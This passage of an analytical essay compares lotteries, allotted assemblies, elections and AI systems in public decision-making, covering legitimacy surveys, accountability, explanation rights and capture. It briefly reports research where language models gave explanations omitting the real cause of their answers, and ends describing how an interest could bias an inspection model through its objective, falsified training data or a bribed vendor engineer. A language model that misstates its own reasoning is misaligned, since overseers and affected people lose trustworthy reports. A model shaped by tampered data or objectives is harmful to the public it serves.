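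Elections bring roughly 40 new people a year into the US Congress, so filling 2,000 seats a year by lottery would make the average person's chance of serving about 50 times higher, as well as more equal. But the chances would be less equal if service were voluntary. Suppose one person in five would accept a seat and the rest would always refuse. Organizers would have to invite 10,000 people a year, which would give everyone a 1 in 333 chance of an invitation, but only the willing fifth would have any chance of serving. According to the Boston Review article, someone living off a trust fund could accept much more easily than someone who runs a small shop or cares for a sick grandparent. Good pay would help with the lost income, but it wouldn't keep the shop open while the shopkeeper served.

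Guerrero argues that even a modest chance of real power is worth more than a vote, which almost never changes the result of an election. That seems right for one person's influence on one decision. But voters act together, and all of them can do so at every election, while at least 99.9 percent of people would never serve in one of Guerrero's national legislatures.

The Boston Review article also gives a counterexample to the idea that equal chances are enough. A country could draw its legislators by lot at the age of 18 and let them serve for life. Everyone would have had an equal chance, but the result would look like rule by a small permanent class. A country could even draw one citizen at random and have Landru carry out that person's wishes. Equal chances therefore have little democratic value without short terms and many seats. With both, a lottocracy has an advantage over rule by AI,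 because power keeps returning to ordinary people. Its advantage over elections is much more doubtful.

### What people find legitimate

Surveys can measure whether people accept a way of making decisions (perceived legitimacy), but not whether they ought to accept it (justified legitimacy). Researchers usually ask whether citizens have a say (input), whether the process is fair and open (throughput), and whether the results are good (output).

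*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an online experiment with 572 people that compared EU decisions made by politicians, by AI alone, and by both together. Participants rated AI alone as the least legitimate on input, process and results. They rated politicians alone highest on input, but rated them no differently from politicians working with AI on process and results.

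Studies in other countries have found a similar pattern. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in *Democracy by algorithm*, surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, support was higher for AI that helps members of parliament than for AI that replaces them, and British respondents were especially opposed to replacement. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers three UK studies, found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts. They were more willing to accept AI on issues that don't divide people ideologically.

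People do not want to exclude AI entirely. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of the sample would approve of giving AI 25 percent of the weight in decisions and politicians 75 percent. It also describes the Tokyo suburb of Tama, where a candidate offered voters an "AI mayor" and support for the idea fell in later elections. Most of these surveys are a few years old, and far more people now use AI, so opinions may have changed.

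The results also depend on what people compare AI with. *Ruled by robots* (2024) describes an experiment on dividing money between people, which has no objectively correct answer. Most participants chose an algorithm over an anonymous human to make the decision, but they rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair. People would probably favor AI less over a parliament than over an anonymous stranger, because the participants had not elected the stranger and had no reason to trust them.

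There is less evidence on how people see bodies chosen by lot, and none of these experiments compared such a body with AI. Vittori (2024) asked Italians about different ways to settle two divisive issues. Respondents most liked letting citizens decide alone in a referendum, but also favored consulting experts before parliament decides. This fits Slater's view that people want to authorize decisions themselves, although people's views of how fair a process was were also affected by whether they expected to get the result they wanted.

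A good experiment would describe the same law to everyone and vary only who made it. It could borrow from *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, in which Germann tested with 1,308 people whether it matters how closely a panel resembles the population. One group would read that a representative panel made the law, another that an unrepresentative panel did, a third that parliament did, and a fourth that an AI system did. Half of each group should read about a law they oppose, because people's acceptance of a decision they like is a poor test of legitimacy.

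Perceived legitimacy can also be a poor guide to whether a process deserves support. In a Finnish experiment based on a real citizens' jury on climate policy, reading the jury's recommendations and reasons increased people's trust in it, but details of the jury's design made no difference. People might therefore trust a badly designed panel as much as a good one. Fulay and colleagues raised trust even in outcomes they had fixed in advance.

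More information can move opinion in either direction. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a deliberative poll about using AI for refugee placement, welfare-to-work programs and parole. Participants became more supportive after learning about the specific uses. In another experiment, on tax, welfare and policing, hearing about gains in efficiency made people trust the use of AI more but feel less in control. When they also read that AI decisions could be hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A government that wants informed approval for an AI system should therefore tell people about these risks before it asks them to vote, even though they may then vote against the system.

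## Accountability of lotteries, allotted bodies and AI systems

Accountability means that people who hold power have to answer for how they use it. Authorization gives a decision-maker the right to act, and accountability mostly comes afterward. It has four parts:

- removal: somebody can take the decision-maker out of office or out of use
- punishment: somebody can penalize the decision-maker for misconduct
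- reasons: the decision-maker must explain a decision to the people it affects
- procedural checks: outsiders can verify that a decision followed the rules

The scores below are rough and assume ordinary arrangements, which good design could improve.

| Decision-maker | Removal | Punishment | Reasons | Procedural checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case lottery | Partial | None | Very weak | Strong |
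| Allotted body | Weak | Weak | Fairly strong | Partial |
| Elected official | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| AI system | Partial | None | Weak | Partial |

A case lottery does very well only on procedural checks. The labor inspectorate could publish a numbered list of its 10,000 workplaces and a formula for picking 1,000 of them, then use the winning numbers from the next national lottery as the formula's starting value. Anyone could repeat the calculation. But there is no reason why the draw picked one bakery over another. Nobody can punish the draw, although the government can abolish it and prosecutors can punish an official who left a friend's factory off the list.

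Voters can remove a mayor who closes a library, and a court can jail her if she took a developer's bribe to do it. She will have to defend the closure in public, although she may not give her real reason. Removal by voters is an imprecise sanction, and Vandamme's *Citizens’ assemblies and accountability* cites research showing that voters may punish their representatives for droughts and floods.

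The members of a citizens' assembly go home when their work ends, whatever they recommend, so the public can't threaten them with removal. They can publish their reasons, and observers can check the draw and the list of speakers, but they often can't check the small-group discussions. The Brussels Parliament has committees that mix politicians with randomly selected citizens. A committee can recall its randomly chosen rapporteurs if 90 percent of the group agrees, which makes the rapporteurs answerable to the other members but not to the public.

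An agency can switch off an AI system much faster than it can dismiss a thousand officials, unless it has already let go of the staff who used to do the work. Fines and prison cannot punish software, so any punishment has to fall on the officials who approved it or the company that built it, and each can blame the other. An AI system is easier to audit than a human official if the agency keeps the applicant's file and the exact version of the model, because an auditor can then run the case again with one fact changed.

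### Landa and Pevnick on deference

According to Landa and Pevnick, elections let voters replace a poor representative with a better one and give the representative in office a reason to serve the voters. Both effects depend on voters making their own judgment, even a crude one. In a lottocracy, citizens who are not selected can criticize the allotted legislature or protest against it, but no part of the system requires their opinion, and their role is to defer to the legislature.

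Elections let voters limit the damage a government does by voting it out, but politicians who fear losing office may pander to badly informed voters. A lottocracy removes both this incentive to pander and the voters' power to limit the damage.

Like Lafont's objection, this one applies mainly to allotted bodies that have the final say. Landa and Pevnick accept that people need to defer less when elected institutions or courts can overrule the allotted body. Similarly, voters can hold a minister responsible for an AI system that the minister can overrule or withdraw, but if nobody in office understands the system well enough to overrule it, the public is deferring to it in practice.

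### Scrutiny before and after office in Athens

Athens filled most of its offices by lot and still held its officials to account. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, usually attributed to Aristotle, explains that every magistrate had to pass an examination before taking office, whether he was chosen by lot or by vote. Examiners asked the nine archons, who were among the highest officials, about their parents and grandparents, and whether they treated their parents well, paid their taxes and had served on military expeditions. Witnesses had to confirm the answers, and any citizen could make an accusation before the vote on the candidate.

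After leaving office, every Athenian official had to submit accounts to ten auditors, whom the city also chose by lot. A jury could order an official to repay ten times what he had stolen or taken in bribes. For what Aristotle calls unfair dealing, he paid the assessed sum, or double if he paid late.

Landa and Pevnick reply that harsh penalties would change who agrees to serve. People who accept an office that could ruin them are probably bolder, more confident and more interested in politics than those who refuse. Quotas can't correct for traits like these. Compulsory service would, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict personal freedom too much.

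Jakobi (2023), in *Lottocracy as Democracy*, also opposes reviving the Athenian penalties. Members of an allotted legislature leave after one term anyway, and they made no campaign promises to be judged by. Their role is to contribute their own views, so punishing them for those views would violate their freedom of opinion. And if the wider public could overturn their decisions, uninformed opinion would regain the influence that lottocracy is meant to reduce.

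These are good reasons not to punish members for how they vote, but they do not rule out auditing members for theft and bribery, which was the main purpose of the Athenian audit. Jakobi herself says a society must prevent members from voting a certain way in return for money or a job. A modern audit could examine members' finances, but not their opinions, for a few years after they serve.

Even a later audit might discourage some people from accepting, but organizers could measure the effect. They could send 20,000 invitations and mention the audit in a randomly chosen half. If 4 percent of that half accepted, compared with 5 percent of the other, the difference would be more than three standard errors. A short questionnaire for those who accept would help show whether mentioning the audit also changed what kinds of people accepted.

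Athens also shows how people can abuse a power of removal. Once a year, citizens could vote to exile someone for ten years by writing his name on a piece of pottery. Jakobi reports that archaeologists found 191 pieces used against the statesman Themistocles, written by only fourteen people, which suggests that a small group prepared them for other voters. Bribing a court was much harder, because the city chose its jurors by lot on the morning of the trial and they voted in secret.

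### Accountability through explanation

Vandamme replies to Landa and Pevnick that a body can be accountable without facing elections or penalties. In deliberative accountability, members explain their decisions and respond to criticism. An assembly could publish a reasoned report and let journalists question a spokesperson. Members would still risk public disapproval, which most people dislike even when they can't lose a job over it.

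Jakobi describes a laboratory game in which people divided money between themselves and two other players. Those who had to justify the division to the others chose fairer ones. This is only weak evidence that having to justify decisions makes legislation fairer, because the stakes in legislation are larger and people can invent respectable reasons for selfish choices.

More openness also has drawbacks. If lobbyists can see how each member votes, they can put pressure on individuals, so some supporters of allotted legislatures recommend secret ballots. Having to defend their views in public may also deter people from serving. Vandamme cites a figure that 40 percent of Americans fear public speaking, and thinks the share is probably higher in disadvantaged groups. It therefore seems best to require explanations from the assembly as a whole rather than from individual members.

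Vandamme discusses a right of collective recall for a powerful assembly, which would let citizens dissolve the whole body by petition and referendum. Latvia, Slovakia and six Swiss cantons have such a rule for elected assemblies. A high threshold would reserve recall for emergencies, since an assembly that can never depart from public opinion has little point.

An assembly may depart from public opinion for good reasons, such as its members having learned something or taken a minority's argument seriously. It may also do so because members pursued private interests or because the organizers chose a loaded question or one-sided experts. Vandamme thinks organizers should perhaps be more accountable than members. This seems right, because organizers are usually professionals who wanted the job, and their choices can affect the result more than any one member's can. The same reasoning applies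 to the officials who choose an AI system's data and objective.

### One refused applicant, three appeals

Suppose a city has 100 rent vouchers and 500 eligible families, and Nora's family does not get one. The arguments she can make in an appeal depend on how the city allocated the vouchers.

If the city drew lots for vouchers, an unsuccessful applicant can't argue that she needed one more than the winners did. She can challenge only how the city judged her eligibility and ran the draw. If the office misread her income and left her off the list, she lost only a one-in-five chance of a voucher. The fairest remedy is probably a separate draw for her at the same odds, with a spare voucher in case she wins. Repeating the whole draw would put 100 other families' vouchers at risk because of a mistake about one family. If someone rigged the draw, however, the city would have to repeat it.

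If the city used a score, she can ask why hers was too low. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes two obstacles to getting an answer. The model may combine so many details that even experts can't follow it, or the company that built it may keep it secret. He argues that people can't recognize a decision as justified without reasons they can understand, however accurate the system is.

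Nora may also get a clear reason that is false. Suppose the cutoff for a voucher is 60, she scored 52, and her letter gives her short rental history as the reason. An auditor reruns her file with a longer history and gets 54. When he changes only her postcode, he gets 63. Her rental history lowered her score, but a longer one would not have got her a voucher, and the letter didn't mention the postcode, which made the difference. This can easily happen if a language model writes the letters after a separate model has produced the scores.

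A language model's explanation of its own answer can also be inaccurate. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but an agency should test an explanation by changing the facts it cites and checking whether the answer changes.

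If an official made the decision, Nora can challenge his judgment, for example by arguing that he gave too little weight to a doctor's letter or drew the wrong conclusion from a missed appointment. A more senior official can read the file and disagree with him, but a court will usually ask only whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. The official's stated reasons may be untrue too, and an auditor can't rerun his decision with a different postcode to see whether the result changes. But he can consider a fact that the application form didn't cover, which a score can't reflect.

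Mistakes in a score also affect many people at once. If a benefits office's model misreads seasonal earnings and wrongly refuses 200 people, and only 20 of them appeal, the other 180 will get nothing even if every appeal succeeds. Abiri therefore wants an impartial review that can correct the rule as well as the individual result. In practice, one successful appeal against a model should make the agency recheck every similar case.

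### Legal duties in late 2026

The United Kingdom relies largely on publication. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies use a standard form to describe what an algorithmic tool does and how it affects decisions. This became mandatory for central government in 2024, and there were 59 published records by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

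Coverage is still incomplete. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year, but this excludes the many agencies that work at arm's length from them. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part, and it lets agencies withhold details that would harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the system.

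Nora could learn from a record that a model exists and roughly what it does, but not why it refused her. The record is more useful to journalists and researchers, if they can find it. Australia has required its agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to find or contain little of substance.

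The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so they are subject to requirements such as record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. A city that introduces a benefits score in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting these requirements.

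The Act's transparency rules took effect on August 2, 2026 (Kowalski, 2026), but they mainly concern chatbots and AI-generated content, so they would do little for Nora.

Article 86 would help her more. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that it gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, even if an official makes the final decision. The amendment left that right's starting date at August 2026 but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

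EU data protection law already entitles people to an explanation of some decisions made without human involvement. An Austrian customer was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had actually used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation is close to the auditor's test of Nora's score.

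In the United States, the main federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget. In April 2025, the office replaced its 2024 memorandum, which Abiri describes as current, with M-25-21. The new memorandum gave agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some cases. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it would not help someone refused a voucher by a city.

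None of these rules requires an agency to compare its system with a lottery or to check a random sample of the cases it refused.

### Citizens as reviewers of public AI

Laws like these mostly leave the checking to officials, specialists and people who appeal. Ordinary citizens could also review the systems. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city on work and income, opposed the Smart Check model. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024) describes the council's input on the model's design and use as valuable, but the council could not stop the pilot. Its members knew the welfare system far better than a random sample of residents would, but they didn't represent the taxpayers who wanted fewer wrong payments.

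A panel is more useful if it sees evidence of how well a system works. In 2020, an appointed committee that advises West Midlands Police in England voted against continuing with the existing version of a model for predicting serious violence. The developers had told the committee about a coding error that made the model look far more accurate than it was. Without that information, the committee could only have discussed whether predicting violence was acceptable in principle.

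*Constituency Juries* (2025) proposes a stronger kind of oversight for elected politicians that a city could adapt for AI. About 50 randomly chosen residents of each constituency would question their representative every month, and could censure them or trigger a recall election. Service would be compulsory but last only three months. The proposal gives the jury a power to punish because a politician can wait out mild embarrassment until the next election. Amsterdam's pilot suggests that an agency can also wait out advice it dislikes.

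Landa and Pevnick would object to giving a jury such power. They want allotted bodies to give voters and politicians better information but have no authority of their own. The political theorist Samuel Bagg takes a middle position and would have allotted citizens look for corruption rather than make law.

For AI, a compromise could satisfy most of these concerns. An allotted panel could suspend a system for 60 days, after which an elected official would have to decide in public whether to resume it. The panel would have enough power to make the agency listen, and voters could still punish the official who made the final decision.

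The panel would need to see real cases. If 3 percent of an agency's refusals contain an error that a careful reader would notice, a panel that reads 100 random refusals has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. It would easily miss a problem that affects only a small group. If 2 percent of applicants are seasonal workers, a sample of 100 will include only about two, so the panel should be able to ask for extra files from any group it is worried about. It should also see the results of any random holdout, and have a technician independent of the agency and the vendor rerun cases with changed facts.

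Lay members can't check code, but they can still judge whether the letter Nora received makes sense, whether her postcode should count against her, and whether the agency answered her appeal. They would depend on whoever briefs them and picks the files, so the agency that runs the system should not do either.

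## Where random selection blocks capture and where it does not

An agency can steer a panel of citizens by choosing the files and briefings the panel receives, even if the agency drew the members fairly. Capture occurs when powerful interests steer public decisions to their own advantage, in this way or any other. Suppose a legislature chosen by lot has to set a limit for a chemical in drinking water, and the company that makes the chemical wants a loose one. The company can try to intervene at five points.

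| Point | What the company could do | Effect of choosing members by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Who is chosen | Pay for the campaigns of sympathetic candidates | Blocks this, if the draw is honest |
| What members want while in office | Hint at well-paid jobs afterward | Weakens this, if terms are short |
| What they are told | Supply the studies and the experts | Leaves this open |
| What is on the agenda | Get members to debate household filters instead of the limit | Leaves this open |
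| How the result is carried out | Persuade the regulator to put off testing | Leaves this open |

### Lotteries against factions

Historically, governments used lotteries mostly to control who got into office. Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* draws on Oliver Dowlen's argument that Athens adopted lotteries to make it hard for anyone to promote their followers systematically. Most of the lotteries governments used drew from a small circle of eligible men, so they did little to make officials resemble the public.

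Venice used lots in this way to choose its doge from 1268 until 1797. The Great Council drew thirty of its members and then cut them by lot to nine. Those nine named forty people, each of whom needed at least seven of the nine votes. Another draw cut the forty to twelve, and further rounds of naming and drawing followed until 41 electors chose the doge. A faction with half the seats on the council had only about a 9 percent chance of getting at least seven of the first nine places.

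Florence shows how a faction could get around a lottery. After 1434, the Medici family made sure that friendly officials chose which names went into the bags from which the city drew its magistrates. The city still held draws, but whoever was drawn was likely to be acceptable to the Medici.

The best data come from early parliaments. Cirone and Van Coppenolle's *Bridging the Gap* describes lottery-based committee systems in France, Germany, Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands. Their founders adopted them largely because they distrusted factions. In the French Third Republic, the Chamber of Deputies divided its roughly 580 members at random into 11 groups each year. Within hours, each group chose three people for the powerful 33-seat budget committee.

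Suppose a bloc with 51 percent of the deputies always votes together. If the whole chamber elected the committee by majority vote, the bloc could take all 33 seats. If the deputies were instead split at random into 11 groups of about 53, the bloc would have a majority in only about six groups and so take about 18 seats. But a bloc with 40 percent would usually win one group at most. The system therefore limited narrow majorities without guaranteeing minorities anything, which is partly why the Socialist leader Jean Jaurès wanted to replace it with one that gave parties seats in proportion to their size.

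Cirone and Van Coppenolle collected records on deputies from 1881 to 1914. Landowners and owners of capital, such as factories, made up 10 to 30 percent of the chamber, but on average less than 10 percent of the budget committee. Younger, middle-class and centrist deputies got more than their share of seats. A purely random draw would have given the wealthy owners seats in proportion to their numbers, so the votes within the groups must have kept them out. The lottery probably helped by making those votes hard to arrange in advance.

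In 1910, an attempt to save the lottery failed by 196 votes to 300, and the parties took over committee appointments. Deputies from the better-organized parties were the most likely to support the change. Wealthy owners then became more likely to get seats, and deputies who had recently switched parties became less likely to get them. This fits the theory that the lottery had limited the influence of both wealth and party discipline. But the comparison covers only one parliamentary term before the reform and one after, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

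The lottery did not work everywhere. In Germany, parliamentary factions almost immediately began to influence whom the random groups chose, and by 1893 they had abolished the system. Zubek and van der Togt, in *Committees, Lotteries and Institutional Reform*, found that Dutch committees appointed by lottery between 1868 and 1888 often did not reflect the political preferences of the full chamber. They use the history of more than 400 government bills to show that this made committees less specialized in reviewing legislation, which Dutch members of parliament gave as their reason for wanting more representative committees. So parties may have ended these lotteries partly to gain control and partly to get better committees.

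### Are allotted members harder to buy?

Guerrero told Rutgers Today that ending campaigns and re-election could free politics from "wealthy corporate interests." *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero 2021) argues that voters' ignorance lets elected officials serve such interests, but that the officials may sincerely come to agree with these interests after hearing mostly from the interests' own experts.

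Guerrero thinks that randomly selected legislators would be a poor investment for anyone trying to buy influence. Landa and Pevnick quote his argument that an interest can get its candidate elected by making voters like them, while an advertisement is unlikely to teach a random citizen how to write a particular law. The cost of reaching people before the draw supports his view. In his latest plan, each legislature takes in 150 new members a year. If the chemical company spent $1 on each of 200 million adults, it would pay about $1.3 million for each new member of the legislature that deals with water, and many of them would have forgotten the message by the time they served.

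After the draw, however, the company knows the names of all 450 members and can approach them directly. Landa and Pevnick expect a particularly bad version of the revolving door, in which officials favor an industry and later take jobs in it. By generously rewarding a few former members, a company can show current members what they might gain. Elected representatives who want another term have to limit the favors they do for an industry, because voters might notice, but allotted members will leave office anyway.

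Landa and Pevnick also doubt that resembling the public would prevent this. Once in office, members have interests the public does not share, such as higher salaries and pensions for themselves. They could also sell favors to a small industry, even if most people like them would object.

Inexperience may make randomly selected members even more vulnerable to capture than greed does. Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, cites research suggesting that lobbyists gain power in elected legislatures with term limits because new members know less and rely more on lobbyists for information. This evidence is useful, but the comparison with random selection is imperfect because term-limited legislators can still run for other offices and need donors to do so.

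Umbers also cites figures showing that corporations and trade associations account for about 84 percent of US interest groups' spending on lobbying, and that total spending on lobbying is five times spending on campaign finance. On those figures, abolishing elections would directly remove only about a sixth of the combined total. It could remove more than a sixth of the influence, because campaign donations may help lobbyists get meetings. But a company could still threaten to move jobs abroad, and any responsible legislature would have to take that threat seriously.

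The disagreement depends a good deal on whether voters pay attention. Few of them would notice a loose limit on an obscure chemical, so elected members would be almost as free as allotted ones to do the company a favor. Allotted members would at least owe nothing to donors. Many more voters would notice a change to income tax or abortion law, and the fear of losing office should restrain elected members more. This suggests that a lottery would help most on technical issues, but new members also depend most on other people for information about those issues.

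Banning members from later taking jobs in the industries they regulated would protect them better. One objection, made in Boston Review, is that measures like this could also reduce capture in elected legislatures, so they are not an argument for a lottery. That is mostly right, but a ban might be easier to impose on allotted members, because a bus driver who serves for three years loses little if she can't work for a chemical company afterward. Shorter service helps more, because a company would find it much harder to build relationships and arrange rewards with people who serve for two weeks and whose names are secret until they start.

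### Information, agenda and enforcement

Short service makes members more dependent on the people who brief them. Bagg thinks lawmaking would take years of training to do well, because each law affects others and competes with them for money. Whoever provided that training would become extremely powerful, and interests would try hard to influence them. In *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), a published panel discussion, Bagg adds that interests might find it easier to influence allotted members than elected ones, because allotted members are not tied to broader social groups.

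Guerrero's plan might choose experts at random from a database, with experienced members overseeing the process. This would stop the company from picking its favorite toxicologist, but it would not correct a bias in the field. If the industry funded 70 percent of the toxicologists who study the chemical, a random panel of ten would include about seven with industry funding. The legislature would do better to invite experts from openly opposed sides and make them all disclose who pays them.

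The agenda is open to similar pressure. According to Boston Review, most groups with the time and money to submit proposals to a legislature on water would be special interests. An industry could submit large numbers of proposals to distract members from stricter rules. Guerrero also proposes that members consult a poll of citizens who have followed five day-long discussions of the final proposals. Few people can take a week off for that, so the company could influence the poll by paying sympathizers to attend.

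Guerrero replies to part of this worry by arguing that a general legislature can quietly neglect an issue for years, but one that deals only with water has to keep returning to it, so attempts to capture it should be easier to see. But someone still has to decide whether the water legislature or the industry legislature handles the chemical, and how much money each gets. Bagg expects organizers to settle such questions in private, whereas parties argue about them at least partly in public.

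After the vote, the regulator has to enforce the limit. Landa and Pevnick expect officials to stall on decisions they dislike, because they know the members will soon be gone. With a third of the members leaving each year, nobody who voted for the limit would still be in office after three years. Longer terms would help members control the officials but give the company more time to win over the members. Landa and Pevnick conclude that no term length can solve both problems.

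### Organizers and experts in modern assemblies

Modern assemblies show how much organizers control, but there is little evidence on how often they abuse that control. In 2020, committees of the British Parliament asked Climate Assembly UK how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. The question fixed the date, although many campaigners wanted an earlier one. Parliament had already put the date into law, so this was not necessarily capture, but it shows that a sponsor can settle a major issue before the members meet.

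Sponsors sometimes have money at stake. The Texas electricity companies that held deliberative polls on energy in the 1990s sold the power the participants were discussing. They had environmental and consumer groups help check the briefing materials, which seems the right defense. But checking briefing materials could not have protected the French climate convention's proposals after the convention ended.

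Umbers finds little evidence that assemblies and similar bodies suffer seriously from bias toward elites. But he, Landa and Pevnick warn against expecting the same from bodies that make law. Most assemblies only advise, so lobbyists have little reason to spend money on them, and members can be generous because their recommendations don't directly affect their incomes. British Columbia's assembly had more influence than most, but Landa and Pevnick note that its topic, voting systems, is unusual in having no obvious winners or losers in advance. An assembly's good record on that topic is weak evidence of how it would handle a limit that could cost a company millions.

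Public opinion may do little to guard against one-sided speakers either, because the design of the Finnish climate jury had little effect on people's trust in it. A government could test how much the choice of speakers matters by drawing two panels from the same pool and giving them the same question but different qualified speakers. If the panels often reached different conclusions, the choice of speakers would need much closer control than the random draw of panel members.

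### Bagg's oversight juries

Bagg concludes that randomly chosen citizens should check specific decisions for capture and leave lawmaking to others. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone (2013) similarly argue that random selection is most useful for choosing impartial guardians of the political system.

Bagg's main proposal is the citizen oversight jury. Randomly selected citizens would have to serve for a few days, or a few weeks at most. They would hear opposing sides argue over one official decision, then decide only whether the officials favored a private interest at the public's expense. The law would define the public interest for that kind of case and set the burden of proof. A jury could review a decision on appeal, or automatically if the decision was important enough. Depending on the law, the jury could overturn the decision or send it to judges,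 experts or legislators for further review.

Suppose a ministry awards a $300 million contract for software that scores benefit claims, and a losing bidder complains that the ministry wrote the requirements to suit the winner's product. Randomly selected jurors hear the complaint over two weeks. Neither company can influence who is selected, and the winner has little chance to build a relationship with the jurors in that time. It could still bribe or threaten them, but Bagg argues that bribes and threats are much easier to police than an unspoken promise of a future job. The jurors also depend less on a supposedly neutral organizer, because they get their information from two sides that openly want different results.

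The jury is a weaker check on decisions made before the competition and on changes made after the jury has finished. It can decide whether the ministry favored the winner, but not whether the ministry needed the software. If a vendor persuaded officials to buy an unnecessary system, but the competition to supply it was honest, the jury would find nothing wrong. The winner could also bid low and then negotiate expensive changes to the contract after the jury had finished, so a second jury should review any large change. Bidders who had secretly agreed to share contracts among themselves would not complain, so the government should also send a random sample of awards to juries.

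The burden of proof is harder to set. For defense contracts, Bagg suggests that challengers might have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the beneficiary actively manipulated officials. That standard would miss much of the capture he describes, such as when an official hopes for a job with the vendor or has gradually come to share its views. A lower standard would catch more of these cases but also condemn more honest decisions.

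Suppose that 5 percent of large awards involve capture, and that a jury catches 70 percent of those but also condemns 10 percent of the honest ones. If juries automatically reviewed 1,000 awards, they would condemn 35 captured awards and 95 honest ones, so only 27 percent of their findings against an award would be correct. If they heard 1,000 complaints that a court had already screened, and 40 percent of those were justified, they would condemn 280 captured awards and 60 honest ones, and 82 percent of the findings would be correct. A jury that hears screened complaints could reasonably be allowed to cancel a contract. After an automatic review or a random check, a jury should only be able to order an investigation.

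Bagg's biggest worry is that another body with a veto would protect the status quo. The ministry's current supplier could file a complaint just to delay its replacement, so juries should have strict deadlines. He thinks the concern that jurors would fail to understand technical evidence is exaggerated. His proposal looks much safer than a legislature chosen by lot, and a government could try it on one type of contract before extending it.

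### Rigging the draw

A lottery blocks the first point of capture only if nobody controls the result. Bagg thinks lotteries are especially hard to rig because they are so simple and open. That is true of drawing slips of paper in a crowded hall, but much less true of running a computer program in an office. Eddie Tipton, who was responsible for information security at a US lottery association, secretly added code to its random number generators that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates. He and his associates won prizes in several states before investigators caught him.

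A draw can also be unfair by accident. In the 1969 US draft lottery, officials did not mix the capsules containing birth dates well enough, so men born late in the year were more likely to get low numbers, which the army called first.

An organizer can cheat without rigging the selection software. Suppose half the volunteers for a 100-person panel support a new airport. A fair draw will pick 50 supporters on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the organizer secretly runs the draw 20 times and announces only the result with the most supporters, the panel will have about 59 on average. Inspecting the software would reveal nothing wrong, because each draw was fair.

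Publicly verifiable randomness prevents this. The labor inspectorate could let anyone check its draw by using national lottery numbers, and the same method works for people as long as the organizer follows the right order:

1. It fixes the numbered list of volunteers and publishes a digital fingerprint of it, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. This lets the names stay private.
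2. It publishes the selection program and says which future public numbers it will use.
3. When those numbers appear, it runs the program once, and auditors with access to the list can repeat the calculation.

An organizer who could change the list after seeing the numbers could put a friend in a winning position. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, uses a similar method to choose volunteers for the committee that nominates its leaders. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random numbers every minute for uses like this, though people who don't trust the US government may prefer another source.

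Rivals can produce a random number together without trusting one another. The government, the opposition and a newspaper could each put a number from 0 to 999 in a sealed envelope, open them together, add the numbers and keep the last three digits. As long as one of them chose its number at random and kept it secret, all 1,000 results are equally likely. The rules should require sealed copies in case one party refuses to reveal its number after seeing the others. An organizer using the LEXIMIN algorithm could publish 1,000 numbered panels that meet the quotas, listing some panels more than once to give them higher odds, and use the result to pick one.

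### Who joins the pool

Random selection does not prevent capture if an interest group can fill the pool of volunteers with its supporters. Suppose 1 percent of adults belong to a campaign group that gets all its members to accept any invitation to an assembly, and 5 percent of everyone else accepts. The group would then make up about 17 percent of the volunteers. If half of everyone else accepted, it would make up only 2 percent. Raising the response rate therefore helps prevent capture as well as making the panel more representative. The organizer must also accept only people it invited at random, because the group could send far more supporters to an open call.

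Members of such a group could improve their chances further by giving false answers to the quota questions. The organizer could check the documents of only the people it selects, and replace anyone who lied with a reserve from the group that should have had the seat.

It is harder to detect people who answer truthfully but volunteer because a campaign asked them to. The organizer could ask whether volunteers belong to interested groups, but should be cautious about excluding anyone, since ordinary citizens have every right to join a campaign. Compulsory service would almost eliminate the problem, because the campaign's members would no longer be more likely to serve than anyone else. Bagg would require it for oversight juries, and two weeks of compulsory service is much easier to justify than three years.

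## Whether an optimised system can resist capture as well

Anyone who can influence the people who build an AI system, run it or supply its data can influence its decisions. This is true even though the chemical company can't offer the system a later job, which might make it seem harder to capture than any group of people.

Suppose the labor inspectorate uses a model to choose its 1,000 inspections a year, and a chain of meatpacking plants wants fewer of them. The chain could act at five points:

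- the objective: it persuades the government that the model should predict deaths instead of all serious injuries, because its plants have many injuries but few deaths
- the training data: its plants record serious hand injuries as minor ones, so the model learns that plants like these are safe
- the vendor: it pays an engineer at the software company to change the model so that its plants get lower scores
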